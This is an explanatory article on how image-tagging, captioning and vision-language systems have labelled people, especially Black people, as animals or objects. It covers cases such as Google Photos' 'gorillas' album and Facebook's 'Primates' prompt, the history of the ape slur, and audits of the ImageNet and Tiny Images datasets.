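# Animal and object labels applied to people by image-tagging, captioning and vision-language systems

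## What a dehumanizing label is and how image systems produce one

Software that tags or describes photographs sometimes labels a person as an animal or object. In June 2015, the web developer Jacky Alciné found that Google's photo app had filed pictures of him and a friend, both Black, under "gorilla". "Of all terms, of all derogatory terms to use, that one came up," Alciné said in WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015).

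A dehumanizing label is a word or phrase that names a person as an animal or a thing, or a description that leaves out that its subject is a person. The harm is referent-dependent, meaning that it depends on who or what the word refers to in the image. "Gorilla" is correct under a photograph of a gorilla but degrading under a photograph of Alciné. The harm is also representational, meaning that it comes from how a system depicts a person or group and not from the refusal of a loan, a job or a service. The label harmed Alciné even though Google's app stored and sorted his pictures as it did everyone else's.

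The definition does not require contempt, which software does not have. It is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the harms-based approach, on which dehumanizing people means treating them in ways that harm or diminish their humanity. This approach is based on the treatment itself, so it can apply even when there is no mind behind the treatment.

### How image systems arrive at a word

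Image tagging attaches single words to a picture, mostly so that people can search for it later. Captioning produces a sentence or more. The systems that do these jobs have three main designs, and each design can produce a wrong label in a different way.

The simplest image-labeling system is a classifier with a fixed label set, a list of classes it chooses from. Its makers collect example photographs for every label, and training adjusts a neural network until the photographs score high for their own labels. Given a new picture, the network turns the pixels into a list of numbers and uses them to compute a score for each label. A tagging product then shows the labels whose scores pass a confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a picture of a man scores 0.64 for "gorilla" and 0.55 for "person". The user sees "gorilla" but not "person". A higher threshold for "gorilla" would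 have kept the tag off but left some real gorillas untagged. A higher threshold for every label would also have removed "person" from more photographs of people.

Some classifiers have no threshold and return the label with the highest score, however poor the match. They therefore mislabel any image that fits none of their labels. The largest classifiers of the late 2010s had long lists of labels (one had 1,000 classes, another 18,291), but people still had to write those lists beforehand. If the list has no word for people, a classifier without a threshold can only label a portrait as something else.

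CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, does not use the fixed list. It is a vision-language model, meaning one trained on images and text together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* how they gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space the two networks share. For each batch of *N* pairs, the program compares every image with every text. Only *N* of these *N*² comparisons are between true pairs. The program then adjusts both networks so that the vectors of true pairs point in similar directions and those of the *N*² − *N* false pairs do not. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch required more than a billion comparisons.

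To classify images with CLIP, a user writes the classes as phrases. The text network turns each phrase into a vector, and the program picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no training images for the classes. The user chooses the labels, but the program can only pick from that list. If a tester lists several animals and no phrase that fits the person in the photograph, the program picks one of the animals.

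CLIP can also make errors because the position of a face in the shared space depends on what people wrote beside similar faces online. A classifier trained on hand-labelled images has this problem to a much smaller degree. Much of the text in datasets like CLIP's is alt text, which web authors attach to images for readers who cannot see them. Some of it describes the picture, but some consists of advertising, jokes or insults. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) found hateful alt text in two large public datasets, and models trained on them linked photographs of faces with offensive classes.

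A generative captioning model writes its description one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words already written, and adds one of the likely ones. The probability of a whole caption is the product of the steps:

P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | image) = P(*w*₁ | image) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁, image) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁, image)

OpenAI first tried to build CLIP this way. Radford and colleagues abandoned the design because it learned slowly, which they attributed to the wide variety of descriptions and comments that accompany images on the web.

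Because the probability of each word depends on the words before it, one wrong word can spoil the rest of a caption. Once "monkey" is the subject, "branch" and "climbing" become more probable, and the caption may go on to describe a scene that is not there. The formula also doesn't require a word for a person. "A red coat on a street corner" is fluent and accurate, but incomplete if someone is wearing the coat. Models learn to write such captions from web text. One alt text that Birhane and colleagues reproduce ends with "Personalised Men's Long Sleeve T-Shirt", and if a man is modelling the shirt in a picture like that, the text doesn't mention him.

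Other causes apply to all of these designs. If a training set has few photographs of dark-skinned people, training offers few chances to correct mistakes about them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop deep learning, told WNYC that a machine would need "thousands or millions of examples", not a handful of corrections, to catch the different kinds of error. Poor light removes detail from a face, and an unusual pose hides the familiar outline of a body, so the result depends more on the colour, the background and whatever usually goes with them. These causes are hard to separate afterwards. A wrong tag on two Black friends at a concert could come from too few training images, a learned association or bad stage lighting, and one photograph is not enough to tell which.

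### Why equal errors do unequal harm

An error rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose two taggers each mislabel one in a thousand photographs of people. One applies the label "statue" evenly across all groups, while the other applies "gorilla" only to Black people. Their accuracy is identical, but they are not equally fit for release because of what each word has meant when people have used it to describe other people.

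*Not Yet Human* (Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2008) traces the comparison of Africans to apes back almost to the first European contact with West Africa. Seventeenth-century sailors described people who seemed nearer to apes than to the explorers. Later race theorists presented this as science, with a scale that ran from monkeys and apes to white people and placed Africans partway along it. People used the comparison to justify slavery and control, and it became a fixture of popular culture in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Many film scholars read the 1933 film *King Kong* as a version of it. The comparison persisted even after it was no longer respectable. One of the police officers who took part in the beating of Rodney King in Los Angeles in 1991 had just described a dispute between a Black couple as "something right out of Gorillas in the Mist".

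The comparison is also made outside the United States. *Dismissals for Social Media Hate Speech in South Africa* discusses employees who lost their jobs over posts that called Black people baboons, monkeys or apes, which South African scholars call "simianisation". Baboons had been ancestral or totemic animals for some indigenous peoples of southern Africa, and the San regarded them as nearly human, but settlers classed them with vermin. The insult therefore gets its force from a particular history, not from the animal itself. For the same reason, tagging a white man "gorilla" is as large an error as tagging a Black man that way, but it does less harm.

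Goff and colleagues ran six studies on whether the association still operates in people who would never voice it. In one, 121 male Stanford undergraduates watched a screen that flashed a Black man's face, a white man's face or a meaningless drawing for 30 milliseconds at a time. They then watched animals emerge from visual noise over 41 frames and pressed a key when they could name the animal. They needed 20.2 frames on average to recognise an ape after Black faces, 22.8 after the meaningless drawing and 26.2 after white faces. Results did not differ between white and non-white participants, or between people with high and low scores on a scale of anti-Black prejudice.

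In the next experiments, which reversed the procedure, white students who had unknowingly seen drawings of apes were quicker to find a dot that replaced a Black face than one that replaced a white face. The same happened when the other face was Asian. This suggests that outsider groups are not all equally exposed to this insult, since a general habit of seeing outsiders as less human should have drawn attention to the Asian faces too. In a test that used names and words instead of pictures, 65 white students sorted faster when Black names shared a response key with ape words than when they shared it with words for big cats, even though raters had judged the big cats both more violent and more African. Only 9% of these students said they knew of a stereotype that likens Black people to apes, while 94% said they knew of the one that links Black people with violence.

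Two further studies tested for consequences. In one, white students watched a video of police beating a suspect and rated how justified the beating was on a scale from 1 to 7. Among students who believed the suspect was Black, the average rating was 3.88 for those shown hidden ape words and 2.90 for those shown hidden big-cat words. When students believed the suspect was white, the ape words made no significant difference. The last study examined newspaper coverage of 153 Philadelphia murder cases in which the death penalty was possible. Articles about Black defendants contained an average of 8.5 words with ape associations per case, compared with 2.2 for white defendants. Coverage of Black defendants who were sentenced to death contained about twice as many of these words as coverage of those who were spared.

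These results need more caution than they usually get. The newspaper study is a correlation, with only 15 white defendants, and its word list includes "hunt", "pack" and "net", which are common in ordinary crime reporting. The laboratory samples ranged from 49 to 121 students, all men and almost none of them Black. Studies that small often miss real effects, so an unbroken run of predicted results is a little suspicious. No close replication appears to exist, and the method has a poor record elsewhere. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* reviewed 70 close replications of experiments in which a brief exposure to a word or an image is supposed to shift later judgement. Only 17%, or about twelve, gave a significant result in the original direction. Teams that included one of the original researchers produced twelve successes, so independent teams confirmed almost none of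 the effects. The case for treating "gorilla" on a Black person as a grave error rests on the documented history and on the word's continued use as a slur, which its targets recognise as one, rather than on these experiments.

### Animals, things and people left out

In *Dehumanization* (2006), the psychologist Haslam noted that writers on the subject had rarely explained what humanness was, and he distinguished two senses of it. Uniquely human traits, such as refinement, self-control and moral sensibility, separate people from animals. Human nature consists of traits that are typical of people or central to them, whether or not animals share them; curiosity may be one example. Haslam gives the comparison of wings, which are central to birds but not unique to them. Animalistic dehumanization denies people uniquely human traits and represents them as animals, while mechanistic dehumanization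 denies them human nature and represents them as objects or automata.

Researchers disagree about whether animal words affect an audience in the way this theory suggests. Enock and Over (2023), in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability*, had 208 people in Britain read quotations from voters about two invented political parties. The quotations called one party's members names such as rats, snakes and apes, and criticised the other party in similar sentences without animal names. Readers were more willing to support measures against the party given animal names, such as a petition to dissolve it (58.2 on a 100-point scale, against 47.3). They credited its members with about as many uniquely human traits as the other party's, but saw them as more unpleasant. That change in perceived unpleasantness went along with the extra hostility, while changes in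 perceived humanness did not. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) reported a similar result for attitudes to criminals.

Defenders of the concept reply that the measure is at fault. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* observes that people would credit children with fewer of the listed traits than adults, but not because they think children are less human. It proposes studying how people reason, or fail to reason, about the minds of others instead. This dispute matters less for image labels than it might seem. Nobody who saw Alciné's album would have taken the label literally, and the experiment suggests that an animal word can damage its target even when no reader does, although it tested invented politicians rather than photographs of real people.

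Haslam's distinction is still useful for sorting what image systems produce. Labeling a person as an animal fits the animalistic form. Labeling a person as an object, such as "mannequin", is closer to the mechanistic form, but only loosely, because a tag doesn't describe anyone's warmth or curiosity. Output that doesn't mention a person as a person fits neither form very well. The closest idea in Haslam's review is psychologist Susan Opotow's concept of psychological distance, which includes perceiving others as objects or as nonexistent.

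Animal labels, object labels and omissions are not equally easy to count. An animal word on a photograph that contains only people is obviously an error. An object word is often harder to judge, because if the photograph shows a woman sitting in a chair, someone has to work out whether "chair" refers to her or to the furniture. An omission leaves no word to search for, so a checker has to know that there is a person in the picture and then judge whether the description should have mentioned them. That is clear enough for a portrait but much less so for a passer-by at the edge of a street scene.

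## Reported cases in consumer products, 2015 to 2026

Flickr, a photo-sharing site then owned by Yahoo, began tagging users' pictures automatically in May 2015, several weeks before Alciné opened his album. The tags were often accurate, but the software also tagged some people as "ape" and "animal". CNNMoney reported two examples, Corey Deshon's photograph of a Black man named William and a picture of a white woman wearing face paint. Photographs of concentration camps were tagged "sport" and "jungle gym".

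Imaging Resource's *Flickr faces backlash after new system tags concentration camps 'jungle gyms'* (2015) includes a conversation in which Flickr users complained about an "ape" tag on a photograph of a white woman. Flickr replied that it knew about the inaccurate tags and was working on a fix, and that the software would learn from its mistakes as people deleted them. This meant that someone had to see an offensive tag before the software could learn from it. Flickr corrected the tags on both photographs. It also seems to have removed the word "ape" from the tagging system's vocabulary, as Imaging Resource noticed at the time.

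Google released its Photos app in the same month. Alciné, who was 22, found the "Gorillas" album on Sunday 28 June. Accounts of its contents differ slightly. CBS News, in *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, described selfies he had taken with a friend. Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, described more than 80 pictures of the friend that Alciné had taken almost a year earlier at a concert in Prospect Park, Brooklyn.

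According to Metz, Alciné might have let a single wrong tag go, but not 80. One badly exposed photo can't explain that many wrong tags. They shouldn't be counted as 80 separate errors, though, because the pictures showed the same person on the same evening, probably in similar light, so whatever caused the error in one could have caused it in all of them. The other albums in his screenshot correctly grouped photos of airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes, cars and his brother's graduation. The graduation album shows that the app could label pictures of people correctly in some settings. Caps and gowns may have made that event easier to identify, whereas a face at a concert offers fewer clues.

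Alciné posted the screenshot on Twitter because he thought a public complaint would bring a quicker fix. Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google's social network, answered within an hour and a half, as The New York Times reported in *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People 'Gorillas'* (2015). Zunger asked for permission to examine the data in Alciné's account and called the label "100% not OK". Google resolved the complaint within 14 hours, according to WNYC, and said that it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". It removed the gorilla label and the ability to search for gorillas from the app, a change The New York Times described as temporary. For the longer term, Zunger promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces and work on which words to avoid in photos of people, as the BBC reported in *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*.

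The episode affected Alciné for much longer than 14 hours. In *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent* (2025), he wrote that he had to hide his friend's identity for two years and that he moved from New York to California. He also objected to the people who had excused the label as a fault in beta software, because he thought they were using the product's unfinished state to justify a social problem.

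### What former Google employees blamed

In 2015, Alciné asked what kind of images and people Google had used to train the software. *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) reported an answer from two former Google employees who had worked on it. They said that Google had put too few photos of Black people into its training collection, so the system confused darker-skinned people with gorillas. They also said that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. More testing might have kept the error from reaching the public, though the network would still have learned it.

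In 2017 Deborah Raji worked at Clarifai, a New York start-up that was building a tool to detect pornography. The company trained it on thousands of images from pornography sites and thousands of innocuous stock photos. Most people in the stock photos were white, while those in the pornography were more racially mixed. Skin colour therefore helped to distinguish the two sets, and Metz recounts that the company was unintentionally training the system to identify Black people as pornographic. Google's error may have had a similar cause. If a collection has many pictures of gorillas and very few of dark-skinned people, a network can reduce its training error by treating a dark face as evidence of a gorilla.

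Zunger gave a somewhat different account two years after the incident. He wrote that the training data had included a wide range of people of all races and colours, and he pointed to photography, where standards for a good image still favour white faces. The two accounts are compatible, since a collection can include every group and still have few pictures of one of them. Some people defended Google by mentioning its efforts to photograph "diverse people". Alciné argues that enough data to satisfy an internal quality check may not be enough to keep old assumptions out of the technology.

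The former employees were anonymous and recalling events from years before, but their explanation fits what Zunger said within days of the complaint, when he named the recognition of dark-skinned faces as something to improve. Their account is the best evidence about the cause to come from inside the company. Outsiders cannot confirm it without an independent audit, as AlgorithmWatch noted in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* after running its own tests.

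Collecting more photographs is an obvious remedy, but it can go wrong. In 2019 Google wanted more dark-skinned faces to improve a facial-recognition feature on Android phones. Contractors it had hired to collect the scans reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing". In 2023 a Google spokesman, Michael Marconi, said the company had improved its technology by working with experts and "diversifying our image datasets".

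### Facebook's prompt and the Nest camera

In 2021 Facebook asked people who had watched a video featuring Black men whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The Daily Mail, a British newspaper, had uploaded the video on 27 June 2020. It showed Black men at a birthday celebration and a white man who allegedly called the police to say they were harassing him. It then cut to an unrelated clip of police arresting a Black tenant at his own home. NPR described the video in *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'*.

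Darci Groves, a former content design manager at Facebook, heard about the prompt from a friend who had received it. She sent it to a feedback forum for current and former employees, where a product manager for the company's video service called it "unacceptable" and said that Facebook was "looking into the root cause", according to The Root. Groves also posted the screenshot on Twitter. In a statement to the news agency AFP, Facebook apologised and said it had disabled its entire topic recommendation feature while it investigated. Inquirer Technology carried the statement in *Facebook mistakenly labels black men 'primates'*.

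This case is weaker evidence about image recognition than the Flickr and Google tags. The prompt applied to a whole video, which also showed white people. A system that sorts videos by topic could use the sound, the title or viewers' behaviour as well as the pictures. Facebook blamed its AI but did not specify in its apology which of these had produced the word. The harm to the men in the video does not depend on which one it was, because a viewer who reads "Primates" straight after watching a group of Black men will connect the word with them, as Groves did.

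Some years after the Photos incident, Google was internally testing a home-security camera from its Nest line that used AI to decide whether a person on the property was familiar or a stranger. The software mistook some Black people for animals. Google hurried to fix the error before release, and it never reached customers. The New York Times learned this from one unnamed person who worked at Google at the time, and its report does not give the number of people affected or the conditions of the test.

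If the account is accurate, Google's testing of Nest caught the same kind of error that its testing of Photos had missed, and the public learned of it only because a former employee talked to a reporter. Other companies may well have caught and fixed such errors without anyone outside learning of them.

### Whether race played a part

The photograph of the white woman in face paint can be used to argue against reading these cases as racial. CNNMoney concluded from it that Flickr's algorithm did not appear to take a person's skin colour into account. Google's history offers some support for this argument too. Zunger said in 2015 that Google had previously had a problem with tagging people "of all races" as dogs, and he later wrote that the software had classified white people as dogs and seals. If such software occasionally mislabels people of every race, the gorilla album could be an ordinary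 mistake that happened to match an old slur.

One case involving a Black man and one involving a white woman cannot show that Flickr's errors were equally likely for both groups. Suppose a site tags photographs of 100,000 Black people and a million white people, and labels one in 10,000 of the Black people and one in 100,000 of the white people as apes. Each group would have ten cases, so even a complete list would show an even split, although Black people were ten times as likely to be mislabelled. The woman was also wearing face paint, which hides the colours and contours that most photographs of faces share, so her picture was harder to recognise for a reason unrelated to her race.

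The objection also assumes that software that does not consider race must be equally accurate for people of every race. Flickr's software may well have had no category for race and no instruction to consider skin colour, but it could still have made more mistakes about dark-skinned people if its training photographs included few of them. At Google, the former employees named this as the cause. Their testimony is stronger evidence that race mattered there than the Flickr photographs are that it did not.

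Press reports are likely to exaggerate the difference between groups. A white man whose photos appear in an album called "seals" may find it funny, and a newspaper has little reason to print his screenshot, whereas a Black man whose photos are labelled "gorillas" has a serious complaint. Even if both errors were equally common, the second would appear in the news far more often. Critics of the coverage have argued that reporters did ignore cases of people labelled as dogs or seals. Others reply that Google had good reason to publicise such cases in the summer of 2015, when they would have softened the scandal. Zunger mentioned that people had been labelled as dogs but gave no rates, so his remarks do not show whether white people received animal labels as often as Black people did.

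Case reports are therefore good evidence that image systems in real products have given people animal labels, since one authentic case is enough to prove it and Flickr and Google each acknowledged the errors. The reports cannot establish how often the errors happen or which group they affect more, because nobody outside the companies knows how many pictures of each group the software handled correctly. Counting entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, would not help, because the database files a similar later case as a "variant" of the first reported one, according to the entry for *Incident 587*.

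Error rates are especially hard to estimate from reported cases because these products have so many users. Nearly half a billion people used search in Google Photos each month, according to *Improved search in Google Photos* (Aspinall, 2024). An error that reached one in a million of them would affect about 500 people a month, and any of them could post a screenshot. Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group who had worked with the Photos team, called such an error "the poisoned needle in a haystack". A single published case could come from an extremely rare error or from a fairly common one that most people delete without reporting.

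### The removed primate labels

Google's temporary removal was still in place in January 2018. Wired magazine ran more than 40,000 images of animals through Google Photos and found that the app recognised pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It still found baboons, gibbons and orangutans. Google confirmed to Wired that it had removed the terms from searches and tags because of the 2015 incident, and described image labelling as "nowhere near perfect". The Guardian summarised the test in *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018).

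By then, Google's voice-controlled Assistant and Cloud Vision, its image-recognition service for businesses, both identified gorillas correctly. Google Lens, a camera app that names objects, did not. Google had blocked the word "gorilla" in some products but not others, so the block reflected a decision about where a mistake would be tolerable more than a limit of the technology.

In May 2023 The New York Times ran a similar test to compare four companies, using a much smaller collection of 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. It also found no baboons or orangutans, both of which it had found in Wired's test five years earlier. Google had probably widened the block since 2018, because Marconi told the newspaper that the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, which would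 include baboons and orangutans. The test alone is weaker evidence, since a collection of 44 images can include only a few of each animal and a miss or two might be chance.

Apple's photo app gave almost the same results. It found other animals accurately but missed most primates, and it returned a picture for "gorilla" only if the word was visible in the photograph, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. An iPhone user had complained as early as 2019 that the phone could not find monkeys. Apple declined to comment, so its reason is unconfirmed. Both Apple's app and Google's could find lemurs, which are primates too but look much less like people. A deliberate block on monkeys and apes would explain that pattern better than a general weakness with primates.

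Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals at all, which suggests a poor search function and doesn't show how Microsoft treats primates. A search for "gorilla" in Amazon Photos returned a whole range of primates, and searches for other animals were just as imprecise. Google Lens would suggest a dog's breed but would not name a gorilla, a chimpanzee, a baboon or an orangutan. It showed similar pictures from the web instead, and for the gorilla these were photographs of other gorillas, so the software could match the animal even though it didn't name it.

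Marconi said Google had decided that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and had left by 2023, also defended the decision, arguing that few people need to label a gorilla, while one mistake could spread a harmful stereotype. She had supported removing the label "at least for a while", and it had been gone for eight years when the newspaper ran its test.

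Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, asked how people could trust the software in other settings if its makers had not solved this problem. His concern is hard to answer with Mitchell's argument, because Mitchell compares the value of a word in a photo app with the damage it can do there. Ordóñez is asking about the underlying recognition, which companies also use in products that don't show tags. The New York Times gives navigating cars and finding suspects as examples. Deleting "gorilla" from a list of tags does not change how well a network distinguishes a Black person from an animal. If a network still confuses the two, the photo app hides the mistake, and a product that acts on the same kind of recognition without displaying a word could make the mistake without anyone noticing.

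Ordóñez also suspected that Google and Apple could by then tell people from other primates and were keeping the block to protect their reputations. If so, the block made commercial sense and might not end soon, because restoring the label would please a few people with zoo photographs, while another album labelling people as gorillas would make international news. With the block in place, Google's users could not judge whether its work on recognition had succeeded. Alciné was dismayed to learn that the problem remained and told the newspaper that he would "forever have no faith in this A.I."

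The photo search that both tests examined has since changed. In September 2024 Google began to let users search their pictures with descriptive phrases as well as keywords. It also opened early access to Ask Photos, which answers questions about a user's pictures and now runs on Google's Gemini models. *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that Ask Photos users have been able to switch to the older search from the results page since July 2026. A new test of the primate block would have to try both searches, since one might return gorillas when the other does not. The Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* asserts that the block is still in place nearly a decade later, but this is much weaker evidence than results from a collection of test photographs.

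Google Photos still blocks some search words. In August 2026 a user complained that the app would not search their own pictures for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", in a place where the user said cannabis was legal. The older search reportedly failed on these words too. A search for "hemp" did find the photographs, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026). The pictures were evidently searchable, like the gorillas in Google Lens, and the restriction applied to the word the user typed. This is one user's experience with a different subject, so it is not evidence about primates, but it shows that words can stay blocked even when image recognition improves.

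### Cameras that describe visitors

Home cameras have begun to generate written descriptions of people who come to the door. Ring, Amazon's video doorbell company, introduced Video Descriptions in June 2025 and had extended the feature to more regions by August 2026. Amazon (2025) gives the example "A person is walking up the steps with a black dog." The descriptions are deliberately short and cover only the main subject that triggered the alert and what it is doing. If the software mislabels a person, the rest of such a short description is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

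Google's Nest cameras can detect animals, chiefly dogs and cats. On its help page, Google warns that the software may misidentify a person as an animal if the person is crawling on the ground or bending over to do housework. A picture of a dog on a T-shirt can also trigger an animal alert. Because of these errors, the alert reads "Activity or animal". The warning mentions posture but not skin colour. It confirms that, years after the internal Nest tests, Google still expected its cameras to mistake some people for animals.

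Gemini for Home, which Google offers in 20 countries to subscribers on its most expensive camera plan, writes a specific description of each recorded event. An alert that once read "activity or animal detected" might now read "dog barking and digging in garden", according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*. The new wording is far more useful when the subject is a dog. But if the software described a person on hands and knees as a dog, the description would be a dehumanizing label, whereas the older wording would only have been vague.

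Reviewers have found many mistakes of other kinds in these descriptions. In Digital Camera World's *Ring cameras now have AI commentary*, the reviewer was puzzled by the word "tumbler" in a description of someone pushing a baby carriage. Another description mentioned a person with a stroller, but the clip showed a man looking at his phone. Ars Technica's *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room* found that Gemini for Home made the reverse of the error that Google warns about, reporting a person when the camera had filmed a dog or an empty room. After several false alarms, the reviewer expected to ignore a correct alert. These reviews cover too few households to show how often the software calls a visitor an animal, or whether it does so more often with dark-skinned visitors.

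Published cases may be an even poorer guide to mislabelling by these cameras than they were to mislabelling in photo albums. Alciné could complain because he saw the label himself. A doorbell camera sends its description to the householder, so a courier or neighbour described as an animal will usually never find out, and the householder may delete the alert without telling anyone.

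## What inspection of the training data shows

Companies rarely let outsiders see the photographs used to train their products, so researchers looking for the source of dehumanizing labels have mostly examined public datasets. The older datasets took their labels from a dictionary, and the newer ones take their descriptions from web pages. Researchers found degrading words for people in both kinds, but showing that such a word caused a particular error is much harder.

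### Labels from a dictionary

WordNet is a database of English words that Princeton University began in the 1980s. It groups synonyms, such as "car" and "auto", into sets called synsets. Each synset has a short definition and a place in a hierarchy, in which a chair is a kind of seat, a seat is a kind of furniture, and so on up to "artifact". Like any large dictionary, WordNet includes slurs, and those for people are listed under "person", along with words such as "trumpeter" and "beekeeper".

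Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, wanted to teach software to recognise as many kinds of things as possible, and they took their list of categories from WordNet. They aimed to illustrate most of its 80,000 synsets with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. They looked up each noun in several image search engines. Only about a tenth of the results were right, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. A worker saw a noun, its definition and a page of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained the thing named. The collection grew to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets, of which 2,832 were kinds of people.

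In 2009 the ImageNet team tried to keep slurs out by removing any synset that WordNet's definition marked as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur", according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a review by a group that included several of ImageNet's creators. Some offensive synsets remained, as did others that had an offensive word among their synonyms.

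The workers' instructions also made omissions likely, because a picture counted as correct if it contained the named thing, whatever else was in it. *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019) describes an ImageNet photograph, labeled "toy", of a dark-skinned toddler in dirty clothes clutching a soot-stained doll. The label is dehumanizing if it describes the child, but it more probably refers to the doll, in which case it is accurate and the worker followed the instructions. But a network trained on this picture reduces its error by answering "toy", whether or not it detects the child.

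Another dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, had no human checking at this stage. In *80 million tiny images*, Torralba, Fergus and Freeman describe sending 75,846 of WordNet's nouns to seven image search engines and letting a program download the results for eight months. The program collected 97,245,098 pictures. Removing blank images and duplicates under the same word left 79,302,017. The program shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels so the whole collection would fit on a hard disk.

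Torralba and colleagues checked a sample of 3,526 pictures by hand and found that the accuracy of the labels fell after the first hundred search results for a word, levelling off at about 44%. Labels for animals were right 71% of the time, but labels for people only 44%. Much of this difference is probably because many words for animals describe something visible, while a word such as "creditor" doesn't.

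### ImageNet's words for people

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen drew public attention to ImageNet's labels for people in 2019. They found categories such as "Failure", "Bad Person" and "Nonperson", as well as racist and misogynistic slurs. A photo of a child in sunglasses was labeled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and one of a pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labeled "snob".

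Most of these labels are insults, but they don't classify anyone as an animal or a thing. WordNet puts people, animals and artifacts in separate branches of its hierarchy, so nearly every label in the person branch at least implies that its subject is a person. "Nonperson" is an odd exception. It usually refers to someone whose existence the authorities deny, which nobody could recognise from a photograph.

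Crawford and Paglen also built ImageNet Roulette, a website that labelled photographs uploaded by visitors. A face detector found the faces, and a neural network trained only on ImageNet's person categories chose a label for each. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the project a "provocation". It showed that a network trained on insulting labels will apply them to strangers. It was a poor guide to the software people actually used, because models in research and commercial use had typically learned from a smaller version of ImageNet with almost no categories for people (Wired, 2019). ImageNet Roulette also could not have called anyone a gorilla, because "gorilla" is in ImageNet's animal branch.

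Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, objected that Crawford and Paglen had treated datasets with very different origins, purposes and terms of use as a single category of "training set". Lyons had a stake in the argument, having co-created a set of facial expressions that their essay criticises. The objection is still fair here, because a label's effect depends on how developers use the dataset that contains it.

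The ImageNet team was already reviewing the same categories. Yang and colleagues had 12 graduate students mark each of the 2,832 person synsets as safe or unsafe. Unsafe synsets were either offensive in themselves or "sensitive", meaning that they might offend if someone applied them wrongly. Online workers then rated how easily they could picture each safe synset, from 1 to 5. The team treated synsets with an average of 4 or more as visually recognisable.

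| Person synsets in ImageNet | Synsets | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (offensive or sensitive) | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

The 1,593 synsets classed as unsafe include terms that are not slurs, such as "orphan", "theist" and "Zen Buddhist", which are sensitive because software should not guess such things from a face. Other accounts of the review sometimes misreport its numbers. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) gives 2,674 as the number of synsets the curators wanted to remove, but this combines the 1,593 they planned to delete with the 1,081 they advised people not to train on. Crawford and Paglen said in a statement carried by The Art Newspaper (2019) that the team would remove half of 1.5 million images of people. The proportion is right, but the total in the review is just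 under 1.2 million.

How easily people can picture a word is an imperfect guide to whether a photograph can show what it means. "Daughter" received the maximum score of 5, presumably because people were thinking of someone in particular. To see how the scores related to machine recognition, Yang and colleagues trained a network on 143 of the safe synsets. It was right 63.8% of the time for the easily pictured ones and 53.0% for the others, a fairly weak relationship.

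One synset in this experiment, "ancient", contained pictures of objects, although WordNet defines it as a person who lived in ancient times. The search engines had returned pictures of ancient artifacts, and some workers had approved them. The network identified this category correctly 89% of the time, far above its average of 55.9%, because the artifacts had distinctive colours and shapes. Accuracy measures agreement with the labels, so a network can score highly by learning their mistakes.

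The ImageNet team released a version in 2021 with only the 158 recommended categories for people, but few developers seem to have switched to it. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) surveyed 65 models in a popular software library and found one that used the 2021 version, although 20 of the models were trained after its release. Another 24 used the full 2011 version, which included slurs and was no longer available on the official website. Most of the rest used the smaller version. The 24 models would not necessarily apply the slurs to people, because developers often train a model on a large dataset and then adapt it to a new task with a new list of labels, which replaces the old words. The models may keep some of what they learned about which pictures resemble each other, but the survey did not test for that.

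### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

No one did a similar review of Tiny Images until 2020, by which time researchers had cited it more than 1,700 times. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, examined its list of nouns and found categories named after racist and misogynistic slurs. The category for the N-word contained nearly 2,000 pictures, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. The Register, a technology news site, reported that both pictures of Black people and pictures of monkeys had that label (quoted in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs*, 2020).

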